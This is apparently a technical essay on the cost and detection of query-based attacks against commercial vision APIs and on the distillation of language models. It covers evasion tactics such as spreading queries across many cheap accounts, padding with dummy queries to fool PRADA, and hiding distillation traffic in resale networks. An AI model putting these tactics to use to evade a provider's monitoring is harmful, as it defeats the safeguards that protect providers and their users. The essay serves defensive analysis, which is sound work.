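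Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for existing label-only attacks on a ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so they treated the original class of each image as forbidden. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the attacker loses an account after every seven violations.

| Attack | Total queries (median) | Flagged queries (median) | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
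| OPT ($\ell_2$) | 9,731 | 4,975 | 711 |
| Boundary ($\ell_2$) | 4,555 | 3,843 | 549 |
| Sign-OPT ($\ell_2$) | 2,873 | 1,528 | 219 |
| HopSkipJump ($\ell_2$) | 1,752 | 953 | 137 |
| HopSkipJump ($\ell_\infty$) | 3,591 | 1,789 | 256 |
| RayS ($\ell_\infty$) | 328 | 244 | 35 |

The filter flagged at least half of every attack's queries. Boundary sent less than half as many queries as OPT but would lose 77% as many accounts, because the filter flagged 84% of Boundary's queries and 51% of OPT's.

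They then designed attacks that send fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones, and tested one against a commercial detector of explicit images. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The new one needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. It therefore used 38% more queries but about half as many accounts, 12 instead of 25.

Those account totals are based on Facebook's published policy, under which the seventh violation brings a one-day restriction on posting. They apply to an attacker who abandons each account at that point, although waiting a day would reduce the number needed. At the Cambridge index's average of $0.08 for a Meta account, 25 accounts would cost only $2, or about $10 if four in five verifications failed. Suspending accounts is therefore a weak deterrent if a phone check is the only obstacle to opening new ones.

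Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the rules of Facebook and Twitter (now X) that a flagged query costs the attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They call this an educated guess, and it includes their assumption about how many violations Twitter tolerates. At such a ratio, their $\ell_\infty$ attack is clearly cheaper than earlier ones.

Their $\ell_2$ attacks are harder to justify. On ImageNet, the version with the fewest flagged queries cut them by a factor of about 1.6 compared with HopSkipJump, but sent about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. By these counts, this version saves money only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one, a ratio in the middle of their estimated range. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that such attacks may not be cost-effective against real security systems.

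Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also add to an attack's cost. They describe an attack that sends a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones, on a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. The 100 flagged queries get 10 accounts suspended, but the million unflagged ones require about 400 accounts if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the daily limit.

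An attacker could instead wait until the next day, but would then need about 417 days to send a million queries from one account. The rate limit matters because the attacker has replaced a few queries that risk suspension with many harmless ones. A platform that suspends accounts for violations should therefore also limit harmless uploads, at a level that few honest users reach.

Defenders can still notice an attack that gets fewer of its queries flagged. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert them to suspicious activity, although it doesn't test this.

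A general image-labelling service usually has no forbidden labels, and a service that sells explicit-content detection expects explicit images. The commercial detector in the test charged the same for every query. On such services, a stateful detector can make some queries cost the attacker more than others, because the attacker may lose an account when a query triggers an alarm. For example, the two most successful disguised versions of NES tested against Stateful Detection sent almost the same number of queries, but at $5 an account, one would lose $1,320 worth of accounts and the other $485.

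### Attacks that need one success and attacks that need thousands

An attack pays only if each success is worth more to the attacker than it costs. A cost of $1,475 would deter someone who wants to get one banned picture past a filter as a joke, but not a fraudster who expects to gain $50,000 from the attack. The fraudster might still give up if the attack took a year, since the opportunity may not last that long.

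Some attackers can use one adversarial example thousands of times, for example by posting the same advertisement from many accounts. The cost per use is then tiny, so making the first example more expensive does little to stop them. Blocking copies of the image once somebody has reported it is more effective.

Cost deters attackers most when they need thousands of different adversarial examples, each worth little, and lose an account with every alarm. At 97 alarms per image, a thousand images would use up 97,000 accounts, which would cost $9,700 at $0.10 each or $485,000 at $5 each. If queries were free, an attacker who earned $50 per image would make $40,300 at the lower price and lose $435,000 at the higher one.

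Avoiding alarms while attacking a thousand images could cost far less than a thousand times $1,475, because an attacker working on many dissimilar images at once can share the waiting time between them, and queries about one image help push those about another out of a fixed-length history. A provider that wants to deter bulk attacks should not rely on the figure for a single image.

Attacks that need very few queries per image are cheap even for a thousand images. The Square Attack averages 221 queries per image on Inception-v3, so attacking a thousand images would take about two hours at Google Cloud's default limit and cost $330.

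Transfer attacks cost even less, since each attempt takes one query. Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 model and sent them to another trained on the same images. With a method that aimed for a particular wrong label, 18.8% succeeded. At that rate, an attacker could expect 188 successes from a thousand queries, which fit within Google Cloud's free monthly allowance. Ensemble adversarial training cut the success rate to 1.0%.

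## Detecting attempts to copy a model

In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a target model, records the answers and trains another model on them. The attacker can use this copy to search for adversarial examples, since queries to it are free and the provider can't see them, and then send only the finished examples to the provider. Other attackers want the copy itself, so that they can stop paying for the original or sell a rival service.

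*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured how often a copy gives the same answer as the target and how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the target. Copies trained on labels alone agreed with the target almost as often as copies trained on confidence scores, so hiding the scores does little to prevent copying. But adversarial examples made on the label-only copies fooled the target less often.

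### Natural images and perturbed images

An attacker with a large collection of ordinary pictures can send them all to the target model, even if they don't match its subject. In an attack called KnockoffNets, for example, the attacker might send photographs of clothing to a model that recognises handwritten digits. The answer "7" for a picture of a shoe is useless as a label, but it shows how the target responds to those pixels. A copy trained on enough such answers starts to respond in the same way.

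A near-duplicate detector does not flag these queries because each one is a separate photograph. A limit on the total number of queries still applies to them.

An attacker with few pictures has to make more. A method from Papernot and colleagues starts with a small set of natural images, asks the target to label them and trains a first copy $F'$. It then makes a new image from each earlier image $x$:

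$$x' = x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F'(x), c)\right).$$

Here $c$ is the label that the target gave $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the copy predicts that label. The formula moves each pixel value up or down by $\lambda$, whichever lowers the copy's confidence in $c$. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the copy, and the process repeats. The number of images doubles each round, so 100 images become 1,600 after four rounds.

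Hooda and colleagues say that stateful detectors can also work against extraction because of this similarity between queries. They report that one such detector, SEAT (2021), can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to steal a model. At the Cambridge index's average prices for passing a phone check, 65 accounts would cost about $17 with American numbers and $320 with Japanese ones.

But not every near-duplicate detector would catch these queries. Papernot and colleagues' method used a $\lambda$ of 25.5 brightness levels out of 255, far larger than the probes in most query-based attacks. Even with Blacklight's coarse rounding, about half of the rounded values would change and almost no window would stay intact. Stateful Detection tolerates larger changes, but it averages over 50 neighbours, and after four rounds each image has only 15 close variants. A provider worried about extraction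 should test its detector on extraction attacks, even if it performs well against adversarial examples.

### How PRADA tests an account

PRADA looks at the distances between an account's queries and raises an alarm when they stop following a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It works as follows:

1. The model assigns the new image to a class. PRADA finds the smallest $\ell_2$ distance between this image and the stored images that the same account sent and the model put in the same class.
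2. It adds this distance to a list for the account. It stores the image itself only if the distance is above a limit for that class, which keeps the store small.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
4. It calculates how closely the rest fit a normal distribution and raises an alarm if the fit is worse than a threshold $\delta$.

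The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{(a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n)^2}{(d_1 - \bar{d})^2 + (d_2 - \bar{d})^2 + \dots + (d_n - \bar{d})^2},$$

where $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the distances from smallest to largest, $\bar{d}$ is their average, and the constants $a_1$ to $a_n$ come from the values expected in a normal sample of the same size. $W$ is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a bad one.

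With three distances, the constants are about −0.707, 0 and 0.707. The evenly spaced distances 1, 2 and 3 give $W = 1$. If two are the same, as in 1, 1 and 3, $W$ falls to 0.75.

Extracting a model by perturbing inputs produces many nearly identical distances between queries. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so changing each by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image by $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Hundreds of queries at about this distance from an earlier one produce a spike in the distribution, which lowers $W$.

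Juuti and colleagues expect the distances between honest queries to be normally distributed because the distance between two random points in a box is almost normally distributed. But their method, PRADA, uses the distance from each image to the closest earlier one, which follows a different distribution. The case for PRADA therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theory.

### What PRADA caught

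Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on models for MNIST digits and German traffic signs (GTSRB), using attacks that included two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The table shows how many queries each attack sent before the first alarm, for each model and threshold. The Tramèr attack starts with random images and then searches near the copy's decision boundary.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.96 | GTSRB, 0.87 | GTSRB, 0.90 | GTSRB, 0.94 |
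|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 130 | Missed | Missed | 440 |
| COLOR | Not tested | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| False positive rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1%, without image sequences |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from natural to artificial images, at about query 100 on MNIST and 430 on GTSRB. The Tramèr attack made more than half of its 10,000 queries before it triggered an alarm. Juuti and colleagues don't consider the delay a problem, because that attack is slow at copying neural networks.

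PRADA detected the two earlier extraction attacks with no false positives, as reported in the paper's summary, but at the two lower thresholds it missed T-RND on traffic signs. T-RND changes the images in larger steps, and the resulting distances between them happened to resemble those between natural traffic signs.

A threshold of 0.94 detected T-RND but caused many false alarms on sequences of 30 photographs taken while approaching a sign. The 0.1% false-alarm rate excludes these sequences. A car that photographs the road as it drives would send images like these, and Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not suit every service.

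The false positive rates also come from few customers. For each model, the main test simulated 15 honest customers who sent 6,000 images each, and the rate is the share of 50-query blocks with at least one alarm. Even if none of 15 independent customers triggered an alarm, up to 18% of honest customers could still trigger one (at 95% confidence), which is far too uncertain for a provider that plans to close accounts.

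### Why dummy queries weaken PRADA

PRADA tests the overall shape of the distribution of distances between queries, so an attacker can hide a spike by adding dummy queries that bring the distribution back towards a bell curve. These dummy queries don't help to train the copy.

Juuti and colleagues calculated how many dummy queries an attacker who knew the detection algorithm and its threshold would need to avoid detection. The attacker would need three to ten dummies for each useful query. The Papernot attack on MNIST needed 14,274 dummies for 1,600 useful queries. The Tramèr attack on GTSRB needed the most, with 99,990 dummies for 10,000 useful queries. At Google Cloud's price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, those dummies would raise the bill from $15 to $165, and the attack would take about an hour at 1,800 images a minute.

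These totals are lower limits, because Juuti and colleagues chose suitable distances without making images that matched them. When they tried to make such images, several simple methods failed. Dummy queries therefore take some skill to produce, but a skilled attacker would pay little for them.

Using extra accounts may be even easier. PRADA examines each account separately and tests it only after collecting more than 100 distances. An attacker could therefore split the 1,600-query attack on MNIST across 16 accounts, sending 100 queries from each, and PRADA would never test any of them. An attacker who breaks into an old account has another advantage, because that account's list already holds thousands of normal distances. The provider could reduce this advantage by testing only recent distances.

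PRADA also works poorly against queries that use natural images. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a newer defence, tested PRADA against KnockoffNets by sending clothing pictures to a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier. PRADA was not sensitive enough to these queries to be a suitable defence against this kind of copying. The attacker doesn't need dummy queries because distances between natural pictures already look normal.

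### Other ways to protect a model

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several other defences, including changing the model's answers, watermarking and differential privacy. According to the survey, providers have trouble choosing between them, and protecting a model without making it less useful is especially hard where accuracy matters most.

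Slightly changing the confidence scores disrupts customers least, but it is a weak defence against copying. If the provider keeps the top label correct, the attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels. *D-ADD* concludes that such defences offer almost no protection against attacks that use only labels, which fits Juuti and colleagues' finding that labels are enough for an accurate copy.

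Changing the labels themselves would do more damage to the copy. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the provider could respond to an alarm by returning the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker trains on plausible mistakes. An honest customer who triggered a false alarm would also get these wrong labels.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's behaviour that a copy may inherit. It doesn't prevent copying, but it can help the owner prove later that a rival copied the model. It works the same way whether the queries were natural or perturbed, and it doesn't depend on linking accounts.

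A provider with a specialised model can also check whether an account's images fit the model's subject. For example, if an account sent a thousand pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, the provider would have good reason to review it. A general image-labelling service can't use this check, because almost any photograph is a reasonable query.

### Making a model perform another task

In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker steals the use of a model rather than a copy of it. In one example from *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, the attacker gets an ImageNet classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven types. The attacker shrinks each photograph to 200 × 200 pixels and surrounds it with a frame that fills the rest of the classifier's 224 × 224 input. The frame, called the adversarial program, is the same for every photograph.

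The attacker also assigns six ImageNet labels to each type of lesion. If the classifier outputs "goldfish" or "hammerhead", for instance, the attacker classes the lesion as an early form of skin cancer. The hard part is finding a frame that makes the classifier output a label from the right group.

Without the model's weights, the attacker has to estimate how changes to the frame affect the answers. This takes many queries, each containing one framed photograph with a small random change, so they are again near-duplicates.

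The paper tested Chen and colleagues' Stateful Detection against this attack, using a new encoder for ImageNet and a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table shows the results for skin lesions when the target was AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

| How the attacker made the frame | Queries | Alarms | Accuracy on lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target only | 51,480 | 980 | 79.7% |
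| On another model first, then 4,680 queries | 4,680 | 78 | 78.7% |
| On another model first, then 8,580 queries | 8,580 | 148 | 81.2% |

The 980 alarms in the first row are 97% of the maximum possible for this detector, even though its encoder was poor. The encoder could tell whether two pictures belonged to the same class only 63% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. The probes are apparently so alike that even a weak encoder groups them.

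Preparing the frame on another model cut alarms from 980 to 78 and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The paper describes the detector as still effective in this case, although 78 accounts would cost only $7.80 at $0.10 each.

The query counts in the table may be too low. They equal the number of test photographs (780) multiplied by the number of queries needed to estimate one gradient. But the paper describes training with ten passes over 7,800 photographs. For the attack in the first row, that would take about 5.1 million queries, 100 times the reported number. If the full training has to go through the API, the attacker would lose many more accounts than the table suggests.

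The tests also used an unlimited store and no adaptive attacker, and they covered only the search for a frame. Once the attacker has a frame, each new medical photograph takes one query. Two such queries share only the frame, which is about a fifth of the image. With Blacklight, they would share roughly 5 to 7 of 50 hashes, well below its threshold.

### Distillation of language models

People usually call the extraction of a language model "distillation". The word also covers a legitimate practice, in which companies often train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones. AI companies object when a competitor trains a model on their models' answers without permission.

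In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were running coordinated campaigns to copy their models, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail about detection. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of having more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

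Anthropic made larger claims later in the year. In a letter to US lawmakers, it described a campaign that operators linked to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

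The table shows the cases for which press reports give the numbers of both accounts and exchanges over a known period. The figures are Anthropic's, except those in the last column, which are calculated here as exchanges per account per day.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
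| Alibaba | Busiest day, May to July | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot AI | Ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |

The two figures for Alibaba come from overlapping periods, so they should not be added. It is unclear why the later report mentions so many fewer accounts. It may count only those active at the peak, or only those that used one method.

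Per-account rate limits would have done little against these campaigns. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent one request every 100 seconds. Moonshot's accounts sent about six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users send.

### What gave the campaigns away

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the accounts linked to Alibaba all used one fixed instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning. The questions could vary freely, but Anthropic used the shared instruction to attribute the activity to a single coordinated effort.

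A repeated instruction is not suspicious by itself, because a company that builds a customer-service assistant on a language model will send the same instructions with every question. It becomes suspicious when thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts send it. To catch this, a detector has to compare parts of each request across accounts, whereas an image detector such as Blacklight compares whole pictures.

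In its February account, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The request looks harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Other signals came from accounts and traffic rather than the content of queries. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. It linked campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

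These signals matter most when the requests really are ordinary. According to Infobae, Anthropic claimed in its September report that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Such requests would come from real users, so a detector that looked only at their content would find very little evidence of copying.

Attackers can also mix their queries with other people's traffic. Anthropic describes resale services that combined distillation with unrelated customers' requests across large networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The customers' requests have the same effect as the dummy queries used against PRADA, but the attacker doesn't have to invent them and the customers pay for them.

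### The response and the replies

Anthropic says it built classifiers to recognise distillation, including requests meant to draw out the model's reasoning, and tools to find coordinated accounts. It tightened checks on the education, security-research and start-up programmes that attackers had most often used to open accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training a copy.

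Closing accounts had a limited effect because the resale networks replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The volumes reported in September were much higher than in February, so the measures evidently didn't end the activity, although better detection could explain part of the increase. The defences may have changed one attacker's plans. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found the protections too difficult to get past and moved to an older model.

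Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's February account gives totals and describes signals, but it contains no logs, thresholds or false positive rate, so it doesn't show how many honest customers the company blocked by mistake. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the accused companies and supports limits on chip exports to China.

US agencies have made similar accusations. According to MeriTalk, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said on 8 September 2026 that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' AI development strategy, according to Caixin Global (2026). Their statements support the American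 developers' claims, but may rest partly on information those developers supplied.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked Alibaba for comment but had received no reply when it covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Anthropic's September report named SenseTime among the seven laboratories.

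## Finding out what commercial providers detect

Anthropic has published an outline of how it detects distillation, but without thresholds or error rates. The large vision services disclose less about their monitoring. Outsiders must infer whether a service compares its customers' queries from the provider's documents and from tests on the live service.

### Which documents to read

- The quota page gives the rate limits and often the reason for them. The quota pages of Google, Amazon and Microsoft don't mention comparing images.
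- The data-retention terms state whether the provider keeps images and for how long. A stateful detector needs a store of earlier queries or summaries, so these terms show whether the provider has left itself room for one.
- The abuse policy may describe monitoring and what happens to an account under suspicion.
- Security documents may describe what the provider logs and who can read the logs. Some providers share these only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

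A provider's promise not to store images doesn't necessarily cover fingerprints made from them, and a log it describes as "metadata" may contain nothing about what an image shows.

### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft disclose

The table covers each service's own quota, privacy and FAQ pages. All three companies also have general terms for their cloud services, which a customer should check for monitoring clauses.

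| Service | Are images kept? | Are summaries kept? | Abuse monitoring | Comparison of similar queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | Not on disk for immediate requests; up to a few hours for large jobs | Not mentioned | Temporary logs of request metadata | Not mentioned |
| Amazon Rekognition | Possibly, with no stated period | Only face vectors, for customers who build a face collection | A way to report abuse | Not mentioned |
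| Azure Vision | Not after processing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

According to Google Cloud's *Data Usage FAQ*, updated in August 2026, Google handles immediate requests in memory and doesn't write the images to disk. It has to store the images for large asynchronous jobs, but usually deletes them right after processing. It also temporarily logs metadata, such as the time and size of each request, partly to "combat abuse". Oracle's *Data Handling* describes almost the same arrangement for Oracle's vision service.

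Request times and sizes are enough for a provider to notice an account that suddenly sends thousands of requests of nearly equal size. But a fixed camera produces the same pattern, and this metadata can't show whether two images look alike.

Google's wording doesn't rule out a detector that keeps fingerprints in memory. Blacklight needs only about 2 GB for a million queries, which fits easily in a server's memory. But Google also promises to use customers' content only to provide the Vision API, and the FAQ doesn't specify whether checking that content for attacks counts as providing the service.

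AWS has given itself the most freedom to keep and use customers' images and videos. Its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* state that it may store them to provide and maintain the service, and may use them to improve its AI products unless the customer opts out. The FAQs give no retention period, though customers can ask AWS to delete their images. The entry on abuse says only that people can report suspected misuse, which AWS will then investigate.

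Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Image Analysis* states that Azure keeps neither the images nor the results after processing, as does Microsoft's product page. However, in the forum thread *privacy concerns when working with sensitive documents using Vision API*, a Microsoft employee gives a maximum retention period of 48 hours. The question was about sensitive documents, so the employee may have been referring to text extraction. A customer who needs certainty should get the retention period for each operation in writing.

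OpenAI is more open about its monitoring. According to a reply in the forum thread *For how long does OpenAI Vision API stores processed images?*, OpenAI's documentation allows it to keep customers' content in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Customers can learn from this that OpenAI may keep their content to look for abuse, but not whether it compares similar images.

### What the silence means

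None of the pages for the three vision services mentions comparing similar queries, but the services may still do so without disclosing it. Providers have good reason to keep a detector secret, since an attacker who knows of it can adapt, and little reason to announce that they lack one.

A provider could disclose more without helping attackers much. Blacklight's design is public, and its protection depends on a secret salt and secret offsets. A provider could confirm that it compares queries, and state how long it stores its summaries of them and what happens after a match, without revealing its threshold or secret values.

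A customer with a large contract can ask the provider directly what it detects. The customer should also ask whether the provider compares queries across all accounts, and how often the detector flags ordinary video.

### Attacks on live services

Published attacks on live services give some evidence of what providers do. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report what they describe as the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. They started with a photograph of a dog and changed it until it looked like a particular photograph of skiers, while Google's model still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. No pixel value in the final image differed from that in the skiers photograph by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

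The paper reports neither the number of queries sent in the live attack on Google nor any throttling or blocking. In laboratory tests on Inception-v3, a version of the attack that saw only the top label and its score took a median of 49,624 queries, with the change to the image limited to 0.05. If the live attack took as many, it would have sent Google tens of thousands of near-duplicates, but it may have taken far fewer because it allowed a larger change.

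In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested image detectors from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. (Two other teams, also led by researchers named Li, produced Blacklight and Query Provenance Analysis.) Attacks based on ordinary image processing succeeded almost every time, and more selective changes succeeded over 90% of the time. This is the only live test described here that includes Microsoft's Azure, and it is too old to show how Azure behaves now.

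Later tests on Google Cloud Vision used far fewer queries than the laboratory attacks of 2018. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack guided by the researchers' own set of 20 models changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. *PuriDefense* (2024) describes an attack, limited to 2,500 queries, that changed a single image almost invisibly.

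*DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on 50 images against Baidu's service. Success meant changing the top three labels within a query limit, but the description of the test doesn't give the limit.

The newest test, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), covers four services. The attack uses only the top label and succeeds if the service returns any wrong answer. The table gives the results for two limits on how much each pixel value can change. The averages include only successful attacks.

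| Service | Success, limit 0.05 | Average queries | Success, limit 0.1 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 100% | 19 | 100% | 16 |
| Imagga | 100% | 20 | 100% | 16 |
| Baidu | 90% | 20 | 99% | 16 |
| Tencent | 75% | 20 | 97% | 16 |

An earlier attack did much worse on the same services. At the tighter limit, it succeeded between 33% and 83% of the time and averaged between 26 and 105 queries.

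A 20-query attack would cost three cents at $1.50 per 1,000 images, and Google Cloud's free monthly allowance would cover about 50 of them. An attack this short would finish before a rate limit or a detector like Stateful Detection could stop it.

These success rates probably exaggerate the harm. A general labelling service gives each picture several overlapping labels, and an untargeted attack can succeed by changing only their order. In the skiers example, Google's model returned "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. Swapping those two labels on a real photograph of a dog would count as a successful attack if the test checked only the top label, but the swap would matter to few customers.

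Stricter definitions of success lower attack success rates. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested transfer attacks on three commercial vision services. The best attack succeeded 87.6% of the time on average when the test counted only the top label, and 71.9% when it counted the top five.

### What the live tests reveal about detection

The reports of these query-based tests mention no throttling or blocking. The 2,500-query attack is the most informative of the tests on Google Cloud Vision. If every query had been a near-duplicate, Stateful Detection could have raised up to 49 alarms. The attack would have stopped early if Google had closed the account at the first alarm.

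The 100% success rate in the 2026 test suggests that Google wasn't refusing the attack's queries, because an attack that depends on the model's answers can't work if the provider refuses most of them. Google could still have had a detector that didn't recognise the queries as similar, or one that only marked accounts for later review.

Unlike many attackers, the researchers used properly registered accounts, kept their request rate low and paid where the services charged. A provider that reacts only to high request rates, unpaid bills or suspicious sign-ups would have had no reason to stop them. They acknowledge that such testing may technically break some providers' terms of service, and they planned to notify the four companies once a conference had accepted the paper.

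A tester can also mistake throttling for a faulty request. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs, found one vendor that signals throttling with error 400, the code for a faulty request, instead of 429. The researchers therefore waited four seconds between requests and repeated every request that returned an error in the 400s, because a throttled request usually works later while a faulty one keeps failing.

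Resending a refused image would not identify a near-duplicate detector. Blacklight keeps refusing the same image until it clears its store of past queries, so a second refusal would look like a problem with the file. The tester would also need to send an unrelated image of the same size and format. If the service accepts that image, it refused the first one because of something other than its size or format.

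A customer can run a harmless version of this test, ideally with the provider's permission. The customer sends an hour of frames from a fixed camera, then the same number of varied photographs at the same rate, and compares the errors and delays. A difference would suggest that the service reacts to similar images. Even if there is no difference, the provider may still be flagging accounts without a visible response.

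A paper that describes its attacks as "real world" may not have tested them on a commercial service. Panebianco and colleagues use the phrase in their title, but they ran every attack on their own copy of a ResNet. They say that firewalls may flag sudden spikes in queries, but give no evidence that any provider's firewall does.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

Laboratory and live tests show what attackers could do. Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that this is very different from what attackers actually do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the argument came from a collaboration between industry and universities, which could not identify any real-world attacker who had computed gradients to make an adversarial example.

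This is a reason to doubt that such attacks are common, but it can't show that they are absent. The evidence would mostly be in providers' private logs, a successful attacker has no reason to report the attack, and a company whose filter let through one altered picture may never learn why.

The argument is strongest for systems that outsiders can't query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in a company's traffic. An attacker normally can't send test inputs to one and see its outputs. A vision API is much more exposed because anyone with an account can query it.

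The slogan also doesn't cover attacks that search for an adversarial example without computing a gradient, such as the Square Attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar reply, that an attacker might use fuzzing, which means trying many random variations. The study assumes that this search would otherwise resemble a gradient-based one, but doesn't present it as an observed case.

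A better reason to expect few query-based attacks is that simpler methods often work. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) examines how simple image transformations break the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. Li, Ji and colleagues had similar success with ordinary image processing in 2019. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter will probably try such edits before running a search algorithm. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and questions how well researchers' usual assumptions fit deployed systems.

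There appears to be no public report of a criminal using a query-based attack to fool a commercial vision API. The closest incident data concern the distillation of language models, where Anthropic reports millions of queries sent through thousands of accounts. If those reports are right, real attackers will send queries on a huge scale when the answers are valuable enough, but it is unclear whether anyone would put the same effort into getting a photograph misclassified.

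If these attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are likely to be false. A provider can measure how common attacks are on its own service during the trial run it uses to set the alarm threshold. It can't count earlier attacks if privacy rules required it to delete the images from past queries.

### The privacy cost of keeping queries

Customers send vision services photographs of faces, homes, medical conditions and identity documents. If the provider stores copies, a thief could steal them, an employee could look at them or a court could demand them. Many customers also promise their own users that they will delete images quickly, which they can't do if the provider keeps copies for a detector.

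Storing only hashes removes much of this risk. Nobody can open a Blacklight fingerprint as a picture, and without the secret salt, a thief who copied the store could not work out which images the hashes came from.

A thief who also got the salt and the secret offsets could compute the fingerprint of any picture they already had and check whether a customer had sent it or a very close copy. If the picture were a leaked document or an intimate photograph, confirming that a customer had sent it could by itself do serious harm.

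Rebuilding an unknown picture is much harder, but the difficulty depends on the settings. For CIFAR-10 images, each hash covers 20 values that Blacklight has rounded to one of six levels, which gives $6^{20}$, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible combinations. A computer testing a billion per second would try them all in about six weeks. The 50 hashes would then reveal at most a third of the image's values, coarsely rounded, and the thief would still have to work out where each set of 20 values belonged.

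For ImageNet images, each hash covers 50 values, which gives about $10^{39}$ combinations. That is far too many to try, although plain backgrounds are easier to guess. Even if the thief recovered every piece, the pieces would cover less than 2% of the image.

Other summaries can reveal more. A perceptual hash such as dhash has no secret salt, so anyone can compute it for a known picture and look for a match. Stateful Detection summarises each image as 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike, so a thief could use them to sort stolen records by content.

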